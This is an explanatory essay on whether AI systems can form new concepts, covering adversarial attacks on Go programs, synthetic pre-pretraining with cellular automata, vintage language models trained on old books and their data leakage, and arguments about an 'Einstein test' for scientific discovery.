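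The attacker was not good at Go in general, and amateurs could beat it. Human experts learned the ring strategy and consistently beat several superhuman programs with it. The attack also worked on programs the attacker had never trained against, so the weakness is probably not specific to KataGo.

These networks may never have formed a general concept of a living group, and may instead have learned rules that work for the shapes that come up in ordinary games. For example, a network might estimate how many empty points surround a group by passing a running total from stone to stone. This could work well on a line of stones, but on a ring the total might come round again and count the same points twice. That is only a guess, and the win rates cannot confirm it. If it is right, these networks resemble the Othello network, which learned a collection of narrow rules, and the chess models that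 Balogh and Jelasity got to make illegal moves.

Self-play did not correct KataGo's error because a program that plays itself learns from the positions it tends to reach, and presumably neither side had often tried to surround a large ring. The rules cover such positions, so they were part of KataGo's world, but they were far from its training distribution.

KataGo's developer later added positions from these attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained version from December 2023 still lost 65 per cent of its games to a new version of the attack at 4,096 search steps. The developer added more positions in February 2024, but another attacker beat the May version 56 per cent of the time, even though KataGo was using 65,536 steps. This attack used a larger, more oblong ring. The shapes inside the rings also differed, but these differences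 barely affect the best play and people find them easy to handle.

The extra training seems to have made the attack harder, since the attack's win rates fell. But a player who understands why one ring was captured will not be fooled by an oblong one. Judging by the results up to May 2024, the training seems to have taught a growing list of known cases more than a general concept. This is a failure of training, and other training methods might do better. It doesn't prove that a network could not represent the concept.

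### Many small worlds

KataGo trained on only one game, so it could rely on narrow rules. In DeepMind's XLand, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), agents had to handle a huge number of games. A program generated three-dimensional worlds and multiplayer games set in them, and the agents learned by reinforcement learning without human demonstrations. Each generation of agents started by learning from the best agent of the previous one.

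The trained agents did reasonably well on a wide range of tasks that the researchers had held back from training. They failed completely on only a small percentage, and those were impossible for people too. As in Li and Webb's experiments, the variety in training probably made shortcuts harder to memorise.

But the held-back tasks came from the same simulated space as the training tasks. They tested whether an agent could handle new worlds and games made of familiar elements, which mostly falls under grades 1 and 2. XLand shows that broad practice can produce broad competence inside an artificial world. It doesn't show whether such practice helps outside that world, which researchers have tested more directly with language models.

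### From cellular automata to English

*Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) conjectures that creating intelligence may require "only exposure to complexity". The "edge of chaos" is the region between systems that settle into simple repetition and systems that look random. Taken literally, the conjecture would mean a language model could get much of what it needs from patterns that have nothing to do with language. A weaker version is easier to test. Researchers train a model first on an abstract system and then on ordinary text, and measure whether the first stage helped with the second.

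One abstract system is a language made only of brackets. With two types of bracket, "([()][])" is a valid string because every opening bracket is closed in the right order. To predict the next bracket, a model has to keep track of which ones are still open. Michael Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, got their best results with 128 types and a looser rule that lets brackets of different types cross, as in "([)]". In their largest experiment, a model with a billion weights trained on such strings before it saw 1.6 billion tokens of text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bracket training reduced the model's final error on text by about 0.6 per cent.

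*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used moving patterns instead. Each pattern appears on a grid of 12 × 12 cells, and each cell has one of ten states. The rule is a small neural network with random, fixed weights that computes a cell's next state from the cell and its eight neighbours. The researchers cut each grid into 36 blocks of 2 × 2 cells and turned every block into a token. Two markers, for the start and end of the grid, bring the total to 38 tokens, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens shows a little over 50 successive grids.

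Every sequence has a new rule, so a model cannot do well by memorising one. It has to work out the rule from the earlier grids and then apply it, which is called in-context learning. Lee and colleagues also discarded patterns that a standard compression program could shrink to less than half their size, because those were too predictable.

They trained transformers on 164 million tokens of this material before training them on ordinary text, mathematics or computer code. They measured success by *perplexity*, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. Lower is better, so a 6 per cent improvement would reduce a perplexity of 20 to 18.8. Perplexity on web text improved by 5.8 per cent for a model with 3 billion weights, and by as much as 8.6 per cent for one with 400 million. The gains on mathematics and code were 4 to 5 per cent.

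The comparisons seemed to favour the automata strongly. Automata in the first stage did better than an equal amount of bracket strings or web text, and better than ten times as much web text. On school mathematics problems, the share that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. On BigBench-Lite, a varied set of reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent, compared with 29.7 per cent after a first stage of web text.

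Before moving to text, Lee and colleagues discarded the parts of the model that link tokens to its internal numbers, so a token such as "cat" began with no connection to any pattern of cells. The model therefore cannot have carried over knowledge about particular symbols. They traced most of the benefit to the attention layers, which control how the model uses earlier tokens. This suggests that the model most likely carried over general operations, such as finding an earlier passage that resembles the present one, copying from it, and keeping track of something that changes. Training on bracket strings seems to have taught something similar but narrower, since it was competitive with training on automata mainly for computer code, which is also full of nested brackets.

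### Do the gains survive a better baseline?

Stern and colleagues repeated one of these experiments in October 2026 and found a problem with the comparison. They trained a 400-million-weight model on about 9 billion tokens of web text, with and without the automata. The automata improved perplexity by 5.4 per cent, similar to the original result. The researchers then reduced the typical size of the random numbers used as the model's initial token representations from 1 to 0.02. This change alone improved the model without automata by 9.0 per cent. When both models had the change, the one trained on automata did no better than the other.

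Much of the automata's benefit seems to have come from making up for a poor starting point. The researchers did not search again for the best number of automaton tokens under the new setting, but they then ran broader tests in which they tuned each method separately. Automata and brackets both still helped when the text was limited to 50 or 100 million tokens, which the researchers compare with the amount of language a person may learn from. The advantage had disappeared by a billion tokens.

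The first stage also uses computing power that could go into training on more text. When Stern and colleagues held the total fixed, adding synthetic data never worked better than training on text alone. Even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, repeating them worked better than using 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the computing power on brackets or automata. An 881-million-weight model trained on 50 billion tokens did not benefit either.

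A few benchmark scores did improve at the smallest budget. On a collection of 22 tests, the score rose from 0.088 to 0.108 when the model was first trained on an artificial language about names and what they refer to. But a first stage of ordinary web text from a different source gave 0.106, so the gain was not specific to the artificial language. Stern and colleagues also found that restarting the training procedure between stages puts ordinary text at a disadvantage. Earlier studies had restarted training in their web-text comparisons, which may help explain why automata had appeared to beat real language.

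Stern and colleagues found that models began to get worse at automata and brackets as soon as training on text began, although Lee and colleagues had argued that the model keeps what it learned from automata. To check whether a model might forget the automata themselves but keep the useful habits, the researchers looked at models first trained on computer code. These models also got worse at code, even though its words and symbols mostly continue to appear in ordinary text. Mixing the synthetic data into all of training prevented the forgetting but did not clearly make the models better at text.

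These experiments do not settle the matter for every skill. Stern and colleagues' largest models were less than a third the size of Lee and colleagues', and Stern's team did not repeat the reasoning tests after fine-tuning. They also mention a 2026 study by Yamaguchi and colleagues that reports benchmark gains at a larger scale, although that study kept the initial settings fixed. The results suggest that abstract sequences can teach a model operations that help it learn a language from very little text, and that ordinary text teaches the same operations well enough when there is plenty of it.

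### A world that leaves no trace

Even AlphaZero's success has a limit, because the rules of chess never change and they alone determine whether a statement about chess is true. A new concept, such as the value of a queen, can make the consequences of the rules easier to find, but a concept that changed what counts as true would be a mistake about chess. Chess has no equivalent of "5 − 8 has no answer", a statement that a learner might need to give up. A closed game can therefore test for definable concepts, including ones nobody has thought of, but it cannot reward a new primitive.

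Training on automata has a different limit. The data-processing inequality implies that a model cannot learn facts about our world from data that contain no trace of them. A more complex automaton gives the model more to learn about automata, which may better prepare it to learn chemistry, but it would still have to get the facts of chemistry from another source, such as a book.

The artificial world is not completely separate from ours, because people design it. In Lee and colleagues' automata, what happens to a cell depends only on its surroundings, and the same rule applies everywhere on the grid. Many laws of physics work this way, so the researchers' choice of automaton might give a model an expectation that is useful in our world. But that choice gave the model no information about lead from uranium ores. Every grid in the dataset would have been the same if that lead had turned out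 heavier than ordinary lead instead of lighter.

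## Can a language model trained on old books grasp later ideas?

Old books, unlike chess games and cellular automata, describe our own world, so they can contain traces of things their authors had no concept for. A vintage language model, trained only on such books, might in principle put those traces together. The best documented successes so far are only small changes to examples in the prompt. But these models are weak, so their failures are little evidence of what a stronger model could do. Their training data is also imperfectly filtered, so a success would be hard to trust because later text may have slipped in.

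### The Einstein test

At an AI meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing scientific originality by training a system on all human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915 (El País, *El test de Einstein*, 2026). Hassabis expects a system to pass within the next decade, whereas Zahavy argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that generative AI lacks a mechanism for abduction. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, had already suggested testing a model on a recent discovery it should not know about, to see whether it begins to ask the right questions.

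The 1911 date is fairly generous. By then Einstein had published special relativity, along with the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly turns, by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. General relativity accounts for this. It predicts that with each orbit the ellipse turns by an extra angle of

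6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where M is the Sun's mass, a is half the long axis of the orbit, e measures how stretched the orbit is, and c is the speed of light. For Mercury this comes to 43 arcseconds per century. The evidence for a new theory was therefore already in the astronomical literature, even though the theory had no name.

A grader would have to check more than the number, though. In 1898 a German schoolteacher, Paul Gerber, published the same formula for Mercury, based on a doubtful argument about the speed of gravity. A system trained on everything up to 1911 could copy his formula without any notion of curved space.

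A more detailed version of the Einstein test is designed to make the conditions fair. The developers first submit their system's design, and a committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough. The system receives the knowledge of the time and a description of the problems scientists faced. It can also request experiments, and a team of experts supplies the results if the equipment of the period could have produced them. This partly answers Silver's objection that a system must interact with the world to get beyond inherited ideas. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better. It fails if it insists on a wrong answer or gives up.

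Describing the problem without giving away the solution is hard. One suggested task is to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But hardly anyone before 1905 saw this as a known effect that needed explaining, so asking the question gives away part of the answer.

The standard of formal equivalence is also weaker than it looks. Suppose the committee chooses special relativity and supplies everything published before 1905. That includes a paper of 1904 in which the physicist Hendrik Lorentz gave the theory's central equations. For an observer moving at speed v, Lorentz replaced the time t of an event at position x with

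t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

If two lamps flash at t = 0, one at x = 0 and the other at x = 1 light-second, then for an observer moving at 0.6 times the speed of light the formula gives t′ = 0 for the first flash and t′ = −0.6/0.8 = −0.75 seconds for the second. Lorentz treated t′ as a mathematical aid and still believed in a single true time. Einstein took t′ to be the time shown by the moving observer's clocks, so he had to give up the idea that events simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for all.

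A system could repeat Lorentz's equations and produce a theory formally very close to Einstein's without having the new concept. To show that it had formed a new primitive (grade 4), the graders would need to check whether it had given up the old statement about simultaneity.

### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

Nobody can run either version of the test by telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911, because the model was trained on text about relativity. Such models do imitate old prose well. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that when GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, is asked to write something from 1884, software that dates prose usually places the result within four years of that date.

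In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, the largest vintage model they know of. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They planned to release a larger model in the summer of 2026, at about the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The talkie models in Underwood and colleagues' September comparison still had 13 billion weights.

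Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on web pages. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar in basic language understanding and numeracy. According to the project's software page, talkie-lm, the two sets of training data also differ in subject matter, so a difference in performance may not come from the dates of the texts.

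Levine and colleagues tested how well talkie anticipates the future by measuring its surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. If a model gives a text probability p, the text's surprisal is log₂(1/p) bits. They divided this by the text's length in bytes (roughly, characters) to make short and long descriptions comparable. Surprisal per byte rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

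Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cut-off and 1.61 for later ones. At those averages, a 100-byte description of a later event is about 10¹⁴ times less probable under the model than one of an earlier event. A modern model's bits per byte stayed fairly flat across the same centuries, which suggests that later events are not harder for every model to predict.

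The curve is good evidence that talkie's training data contained little about the later twentieth century, but much weaker evidence about whether talkie can grasp later concepts. A sentence about the transistor would score as surprising partly because the word dates from 1948 and partly because the idea is unfamiliar, and the measure adds the two effects together. Many events also involve no new concept. An unexpected election winner is only a new instance (grade 1), and predicting one would require good forecasting rather than a new way of describing the world. A more informative test might compare true and false accounts of a later invention, both written in the vocabulary of 1930.

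### Can it learn Python?

Levine and colleagues' programming test comes closer to testing whether talkie can grasp a later idea. Digital computers did not exist in 1930, so a model trained only on text from before they existed has to learn a programming language entirely from its prompt. The researchers used HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, to test vintage models of several sizes, each paired with a modern one. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct.

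The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training data included code, but they improved slowly as they got bigger. Every correct solution they wrote was either a simple one-line program, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples.

The most interesting solution was for a cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, so that "cab" becomes "hfg". If the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, the function replaces letter x with

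y = (x + 5) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26, which makes the alphabet start again after z. Talkie had to write a function that decodes the message, which requires

x = (y − 5) mod 26

It copied the body of the encoding function and changed one character, the plus sign before the 5, to a minus sign.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is possible, but chance could also explain the result. The line that talkie copied contains only three plus or minus signs. A model that copied it and flipped one sign at random would be right a third of the time, and would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. To distinguish understanding from luck, it would help to know how often talkie changed the right sign, and whether it could also reverse a function that needed two changes.

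Even on the generous reading, the solution is a new combination (grade 2). Julius Caesar used ciphers of this type, and the idea that subtraction undoes addition is older still. The notation was unfamiliar, but the prompt supplied it. Learning a notation from examples is in-context learning, and a person who learned one that way would not have invented programming.

The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, points out that a clever person from the 1930s could easily learn Python. He concludes that talkie cannot, "not really", though he adds that the tests are only preliminary. The comparison is a little unfair, because the person would presumably practise for weeks on a computer that rejected their mistakes. Talkie was given a handful of examples and no feedback between attempts. A closer comparison would also give talkie practice, by fine-tuning it on programs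 it had written and run.

Levine and colleagues also suggest asking whether vintage models can arrive at inventions from after their cut-offs. Their examples are Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's paper on computation of 1936 and Chester Carlson's patent on xerography, the process behind the photocopier, of 1942. These would demand rather different things from a model:

- People had built experimental helicopters well before 1930, so Sikorsky's design is mostly a new combination.
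- Xerography combines two effects that were known in the nineteenth century. Light makes some materials lose their electric charge, and powder sticks to a charged surface. If someone projects a page onto a charged plate, the charge remains only under the dark letters, and the powder reproduces them.
- Turing defined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. All those terms were available in 1930, so the machine is a definable concept (grade 3), although it was an important one that nobody had defined.

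Unlike general relativity, none of the three requires a model to reject a statement about nature that its books treat as true. A vintage model could therefore make real progress on this list and still be far from passing the Einstein test.

### How Roosevelt got into 1930

One version of talkie answered a question about who was president of the United States in 1936 and what laws he signed, naming Franklin D. Roosevelt and three laws from the New Deal, his programme against the Depression. A model might have guessed the name, since Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, but it is very unlikely to have guessed the laws. The answer gave the wrong year for two of them, so errors do not show that a model worked out an answer for itself. Levine and colleagues say the 13-billion-weight version also learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division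 of Germany.

They attribute this to imperfect filtering. The program they used removes documents that contain short phrases typical of later periods, but it missed some. A library catalogue can give the wrong date for a document, or an old book can have a modern introduction or footnotes. A model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, which Luo and colleagues mention, sometimes writes "Digitized by Google".

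Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English text dated 1700 to 1913. It nevertheless learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version learned about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the first fact to a series of reports on mineral resources that began in 1882, and the second to a journal of the House of Representatives that began in 1789. The catalogue could date every volume in a series by the year the series began, so later volumes passed the filter.

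Dating is harder still when books have no recorded date. In *Lüshi-1840*, Alex Liu (2026) set out to train a model on Chinese texts written before 1840. In his first attempt, he dated many books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. This placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. When Liu gave the model trained on these books a list of reign names up to the one current in 1840, it added the next one, suggesting that its training data included later texts.

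Transcription can also introduce modern knowledge into the text of old books. Levine and colleagues found that newer programs for reading scanned pages are more accurate than older ones but sometimes insert modern facts. These programs contain language models, which fill in illegible passages with whatever seems likely today.

A model also needs fine-tuning before it can hold a conversation, and the usual training material is modern. Levine and colleagues took example questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used two modern models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this inevitably affects talkie's behaviour, and an earlier version spoke in listicles after the process.

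Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for the answers in TypewriterLM's fine-tuning data. Each answer could use only words from a particular old passage, plus a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this", and they discarded any that broke the rule. An answer could include "relativity", for example, only if the old passage contained the word. The rule did not apply to the questions. A modern model wrote some of them, although people checked those for anachronisms.

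### How much can a cut-off test detect?

Luo and colleagues also asked several vintage models about 1,744 events, some from before each model's cut-off and some from after. An answer passed if a modern model judged that it contained correct information that was not already in the question. Talkie passed for 53.3 per cent of the events before its cut-off and 0.9 per cent of those after it. Of the two fine-tuned versions of TypewriterLM, the one better at exact recall passed for 20.3 per cent of earlier events and 0.6 per cent of later ones.

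The low figures for later events are reassuring, but they probably understate the leakage, because much of a model's training data is not retained or does not show up in its output. TypewriterLM produced correct statements about only a fifth of the earlier events. If the same rate holds for leaked events, then about 3 per cent (0.6/20.3) of the later events are in its data, or about 35 events instead of the seven or so that the test detected. This estimate is rough. The true number would be higher if leaked events appear less often in the data than earlier ones, as they probably do, and lower if some correct answers were lucky guesses.

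Liu's second attempt shows more directly what such tests can miss. He had a modern language model classify the undated books, deleted paragraphs that contained late names or dates, and trained a new model with 983 million weights. Relative to a modern model, its surprise was 38 per cent higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, so the filter had clearly removed most of the later material. But when Liu searched the training data for clues that the filter had not used, he found at least four entire books apparently from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924, none of which his tests on the model itself had revealed.

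A surprise curve can therefore show that a model has read little about a period, but it cannot rule out that the model has read a few pages about it. A few pages probably don't matter for most historical research, but they matter much more for the Einstein test, since a short footnote could contain the essential idea of general relativity. People also cannot check all of talkie's training data by hand, because it would fill about 520 million pages at 500 tokens a page.

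Liu also found that his model's surprise began to rise about two decades before 1840. Its Chinese sources for this period are mainly court chronicles, and officials did not compile the chronicle of the reign that began in 1821 until 1856. Surprise also rose in TypewriterLM and other English models shortly before their cut-offs, probably because people often write about events years later. This delay would handicap a model in the Einstein test. The first textbook on special relativity appeared in 1911, so a model with a cut-off that year would have been trained on very little text about the theory it was supposed to extend.

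### Hints from a modern judge

Modern ideas can also leak into a model after it has been trained on old text, if whoever marks its answers knows the modern theory. For example, Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion weights and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text up to 1900. Hla then gave it problems about black-body radiation, the photoelectric effect and relativity, and rewarded it based on a modern model's judgement of its answers.

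In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. In 1902 Philipp Lenard found that brighter light releases more electrons but does not make them any faster. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers energy in separate amounts, each proportional to the light's frequency f. The greatest energy an electron can leave with is

E = hf − W

where h is a constant and W is the energy needed to escape from the metal. For sodium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts, a unit of energy suited to single electrons. Violet light delivers about 3.1 electronvolts at a time, so electrons can leave with up to 0.8. Red light delivers about 1.8, so it releases none, however bright it is.

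Training data that ends in 1900 can't include what Lenard measured in 1902, so the prompt has to supply his result. This means someone has already picked out the observation that matters.

The reward can reveal even more. A judge's choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, but 20 choices are enough to pick out one of 2²⁰ (about a million) hypotheses, and reinforcement learning typically uses thousands. A judge that knows about light quanta will tend to prefer answers that resemble that idea, so the model can get closer to Einstein's theory without any evidence for it. Under the data-processing inequality, the judge's preferences count as part of the data, and they contain information from after 1900. A safer reward would depend only on whether the model's formula correctly predicts measurements, including ones it has not seen.

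An answer can also seem more impressive than it is. Newton described light as a stream of particles in his *Opticks* of 1704, so a vintage model that says light comes in particles may only be repeating him. Newton did not know that the energy of each particle depends on the light's frequency. A model would have a much better claim to grade 4 if it stated this relation and rejected the older view that light of any colour could release electrons if it was bright enough.

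GPT-1900 would in any case have been a weak candidate. When Luo and colleagues asked it about events from before its cut-off, it gave the correct year and some correct detail for only 5.6 per cent of them. They also note that it was fine-tuned on answers written freely by a modern language model, so its way of answering questions was not purely that of 1900.

### Small models and bad scans

Leakage makes vintage models look better than they are, but other problems make them look worse. Luo and colleagues compared several models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which guessing would score about 25 per cent:

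| Model | Weights | Text up to | ARC-Easy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 2019 | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% |

TypewriterLM scored 27.9 per cent on the harder version of the test, barely better than guessing. If a model cannot answer school science questions, its failure to discover relativity is very weak evidence about whether old books are sufficient, especially since most physicists of 1911 failed to discover it too.

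Some, but not all, of the gap comes from the language of the questions. Luo and colleagues rewrote 2,048 questions in older prose, using a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. "Baking cookies", for example, could become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0.

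Poor scans also make training much less efficient. Levine and colleagues reproduce a machine transcription of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in which "emerald green" becomes strings of stray letters and symbols. In their experiments, models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70 per cent.

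Vintage models may also have learned more than their written answers show. Underwood and colleagues tested talkie with questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. When they checked which of several possible answers the model gave the highest probability, the version without fine-tuning was right on 44 per cent of questions about knowledge and inference, compared with 34 per cent for its modern twin. When it had to write the answers itself, it got only 20 per cent right. Guessing among the options accounts for some of this difference, but probably not all of it. GPT-6 Astra got 96 per cent right in its own words. Much of the gap between talkie and GPT-6 Astra is due to skill in answering questions, so someone who tested talkie on a new idea could easily mistake a lack of that skill for a failure to grasp the idea.

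More text should help with several of these problems. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. But Luo and colleagues expect leakage to become harder to control as the datasets grow. A cut-off of 1911 would also exclude two decades of the text available to talkie.

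The choice of language also matters. Talkie and TypewriterLM were both trained mainly on English text. Almost 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's training data come from books in Harvard's library, and about 0.1 per cent from Royal Society scientific papers. Einstein published his early work on relativity in German, so a model trained on a similar collection up to 1911 would miss the original papers, including the one in which he first connected gravity with acceleration.

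## Can a language model invent the concept that a new theory needs?

No language model has clearly invented a concept that a new theory needed, but the main arguments that none can do so are inconclusive. Vintage models are too weak to settle the question, so both sides rely on the history of science and on tests of much stronger models. In those tests, the best models of 2026 find many of the hidden rules of worlds they have never read about. This is good evidence that they can discover rules, but weak evidence that they could go beyond a limited stock of concepts, because they learned from a very rich one.

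### The argument from general relativity

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, uses a distinction between three kinds of reasoning from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who illustrated it with a bag of beans. *Deduction* goes from "all the beans in this bag are white" and "these beans are from this bag" to "these beans are white". If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. *Induction* goes from seeing that many beans from the bag are white to concluding that all the beans in it are white. *Abduction* goes from something that needs explaining, such as a handful of white beans on a table, to a possible explanation, such as that they came from the bag. Zahavy also uses the term for proposing a new rule to explain a surprising result.

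He then argues from the history of general relativity in four steps:

1. Einstein could not have deduced the theory, because deduction needs axioms to start from, and the axioms were the new part.
2. He could not have reached it by induction, because the old theory left almost no error to remove. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's weight is proportional to its inertia. The one known failure was the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet they named Vulcan.
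3. He must therefore have used abduction. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed lift that accelerates through empty space. Anything the physicist lets go of appears to fall, as it would on Earth, and Einstein proposed that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing.
4. Language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but they have only text, and no experience of falling on which to base such a simulation. Zahavy concludes that they are "structurally incapable" of the leap.

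Zahavy concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity from the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915, and might avoid his worst mistake, which delayed him by two years. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but they rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations disagreed with Newton's law for weak gravity. Zahavy expects that a machine could find such errors by searching systematically through the assumptions. He also limits his argument to the physical sciences, since a mathematician has no material world to simulate.

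### Was there really no error to learn from?

Zahavy is right that the error was tiny. Mercury goes around the Sun about 415 times a century, or some 540 million arcseconds, and Newton's theory was off by 43 arcseconds. A network trained to predict the positions of planets would gain almost nothing by removing an error of less than one part in ten million.

Astronomers, however, compared the error with the accuracy of their measurements, not with the length of the orbit. By the 1890s they knew the figure to within about 2 arcseconds, so the discrepancy was roughly 20 times the uncertainty. A learner that checked whether its errors were larger than chance allows would have clearly detected a problem, but the check would not have shown whether to add a planet or replace a law.

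General relativity covers gravity and inertia with one set of equations, so someone who sees discovery as compression might call it the shorter theory. Zahavy replies that this simplicity is visible only at the end. Until then the theory gets longer, because the geometry of curved space has to be added first, while Vulcan adds only a few numbers. Proposing an unseen planet had also worked for Uranus, where it led astronomers to Neptune. But a planet of the size required of Vulcan should have been visible during solar eclipses, and by 1910 careful searches had found nothing. A patient learner could have dropped Vulcan on this evidence, although that alone would not have led it to curved space.

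The argument also has a gap between its second and fourth steps. An error signal matters while a network is training, but a language model answering a question about gravity is not training on planetary positions. It produces hypotheses from what it has already learned, and it could produce one that no measurement had shown to be necessary.

Zahavy himself regards Chollet's ARC puzzles as a test of abduction, because each puzzle gives only two to five examples, too few for statistical inference, and no instructions to deduce the answer from. If he is right, Mondorf and colleagues' results on similar puzzles show that language models already have some capacity for abduction.

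### What would a simulator add?

Zahavy replies that ARC tests only half of what Einstein did. Einstein also invented the situation that needed explaining, by imagining what the physicist in the lift would feel. Zahavy proposes a simulated world in which a system can act, and mentions Genie, a DeepMind system that generates environments an agent can control. The system has to be able to cut the lift's cable and see what happens, which it could not do by watching a video.

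Suppose that a system had such a simulator in 1907, and that it followed the physics of the time. In a lift standing on Earth, a ball accelerates downwards at

(gravitational mass / inertial mass) × g

where g is 9.8 metres per second per second. The two masses are equal, so every ball falls at the same rate. In a lift that accelerates through space at g, every ball appears to fall at that rate too. A system that ran both simulations could notice the match and guess that it was no coincidence.

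Now suppose that someone shines a beam of light across each lift. In the accelerating one, the floor catches up with the beam, so the beam appears to curve downwards. In the lift on Earth, the simulator would show a straight beam, because physicists generally assumed that gravity does not affect light. The two lifts would then look different, and the system would have a reason to reject its guess. Einstein kept the guess and predicted that gravity bends light. Across a lift 3 metres wide, a beam travelling at 300 million metres per second falls by

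½ × 9.8 × (3 / 300,000,000)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres

This is less than the width of a proton, so no camera or human sense could have detected it. A simulator learned from experience might therefore suggest Einstein's principle but give the wrong answer about its best-known consequence. It would be a verifier built from the old concepts, like the answer key that marks −3 wrong.

A more practical doubt comes from the video models of Kang and colleagues, which failed on speeds outside their training range. A world model with the same weakness would be least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where thought experiments are most useful.

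Even if the leap requires some kind of simulation, that does not show that language models are "structurally" incapable of it. They can write and run simulations as computer code, and many now accept pictures as well as text. Zahavy's history is a good argument that better prediction alone would not have produced general relativity. But to show that a language model could never produce it, he would need to explain why no training or tools could supply what is missing.

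### Can contradictions replace the missing error?

Einstein had a reason besides data to look for a new theory, because two successful theories disagreed. Zahavy accepts that a model could detect such a disagreement, much as it might find a bug in a program, but adds that "identifying the error is distinct from generating the fix".

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, physicists Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) say they think contradictions could also guide the search for the fix. Proof assistants such as Lean check that a conclusion follows from fixed axioms. The physicists propose a system, which they have not built, where the axioms can change. An AI would suggest temporary axioms, and algebra software would derive the consequences. Whenever these contradicted each other or the data, the AI would revise the axioms. Contradictions would guide the system as prediction error guides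 ordinary training.

The events of 1905 give some idea of how much a contradiction can reveal. Physicists had reasons to believe three things:

- Light travels at a speed c that follows from Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism.
- The laws of physics are the same for everyone who moves at a steady speed.
- Speeds subtract, so someone who chases a beam at speed v finds that it moves away at c − v.

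According to the first two statements, someone who chases a light beam at half the speed of light still finds that it moves away at c. According to the third, it moves away at c/2. Giving up any one of the three removes the contradiction, and physicists tried all three. Walther Ritz gave up the first by changing Maxwell's equations. Believers in the ether, a medium supposed to carry light, gave up the second. Einstein gave up the third. The contradiction proved that something was wrong, but physicists needed observations to choose between the options, such as the measurements of double stars that later counted against Ritz.

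The theory of gravity developed in the same way. Newton's force acts instantly at any distance, while in special relativity no influence travels faster than light. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström removed this contradiction with a theory much simpler than Einstein's. But his theory implied that Mercury's ellipse should turn backwards by about 7 arcseconds per century, whereas astronomers had measured a forward turn of 43. The contradiction gave physicists a reason to look for a new theory, and the tiny error that Zahavy discounts helped them choose the right one. An AI system could probably use contradictions in the same way if it could also come up with candidate theories.

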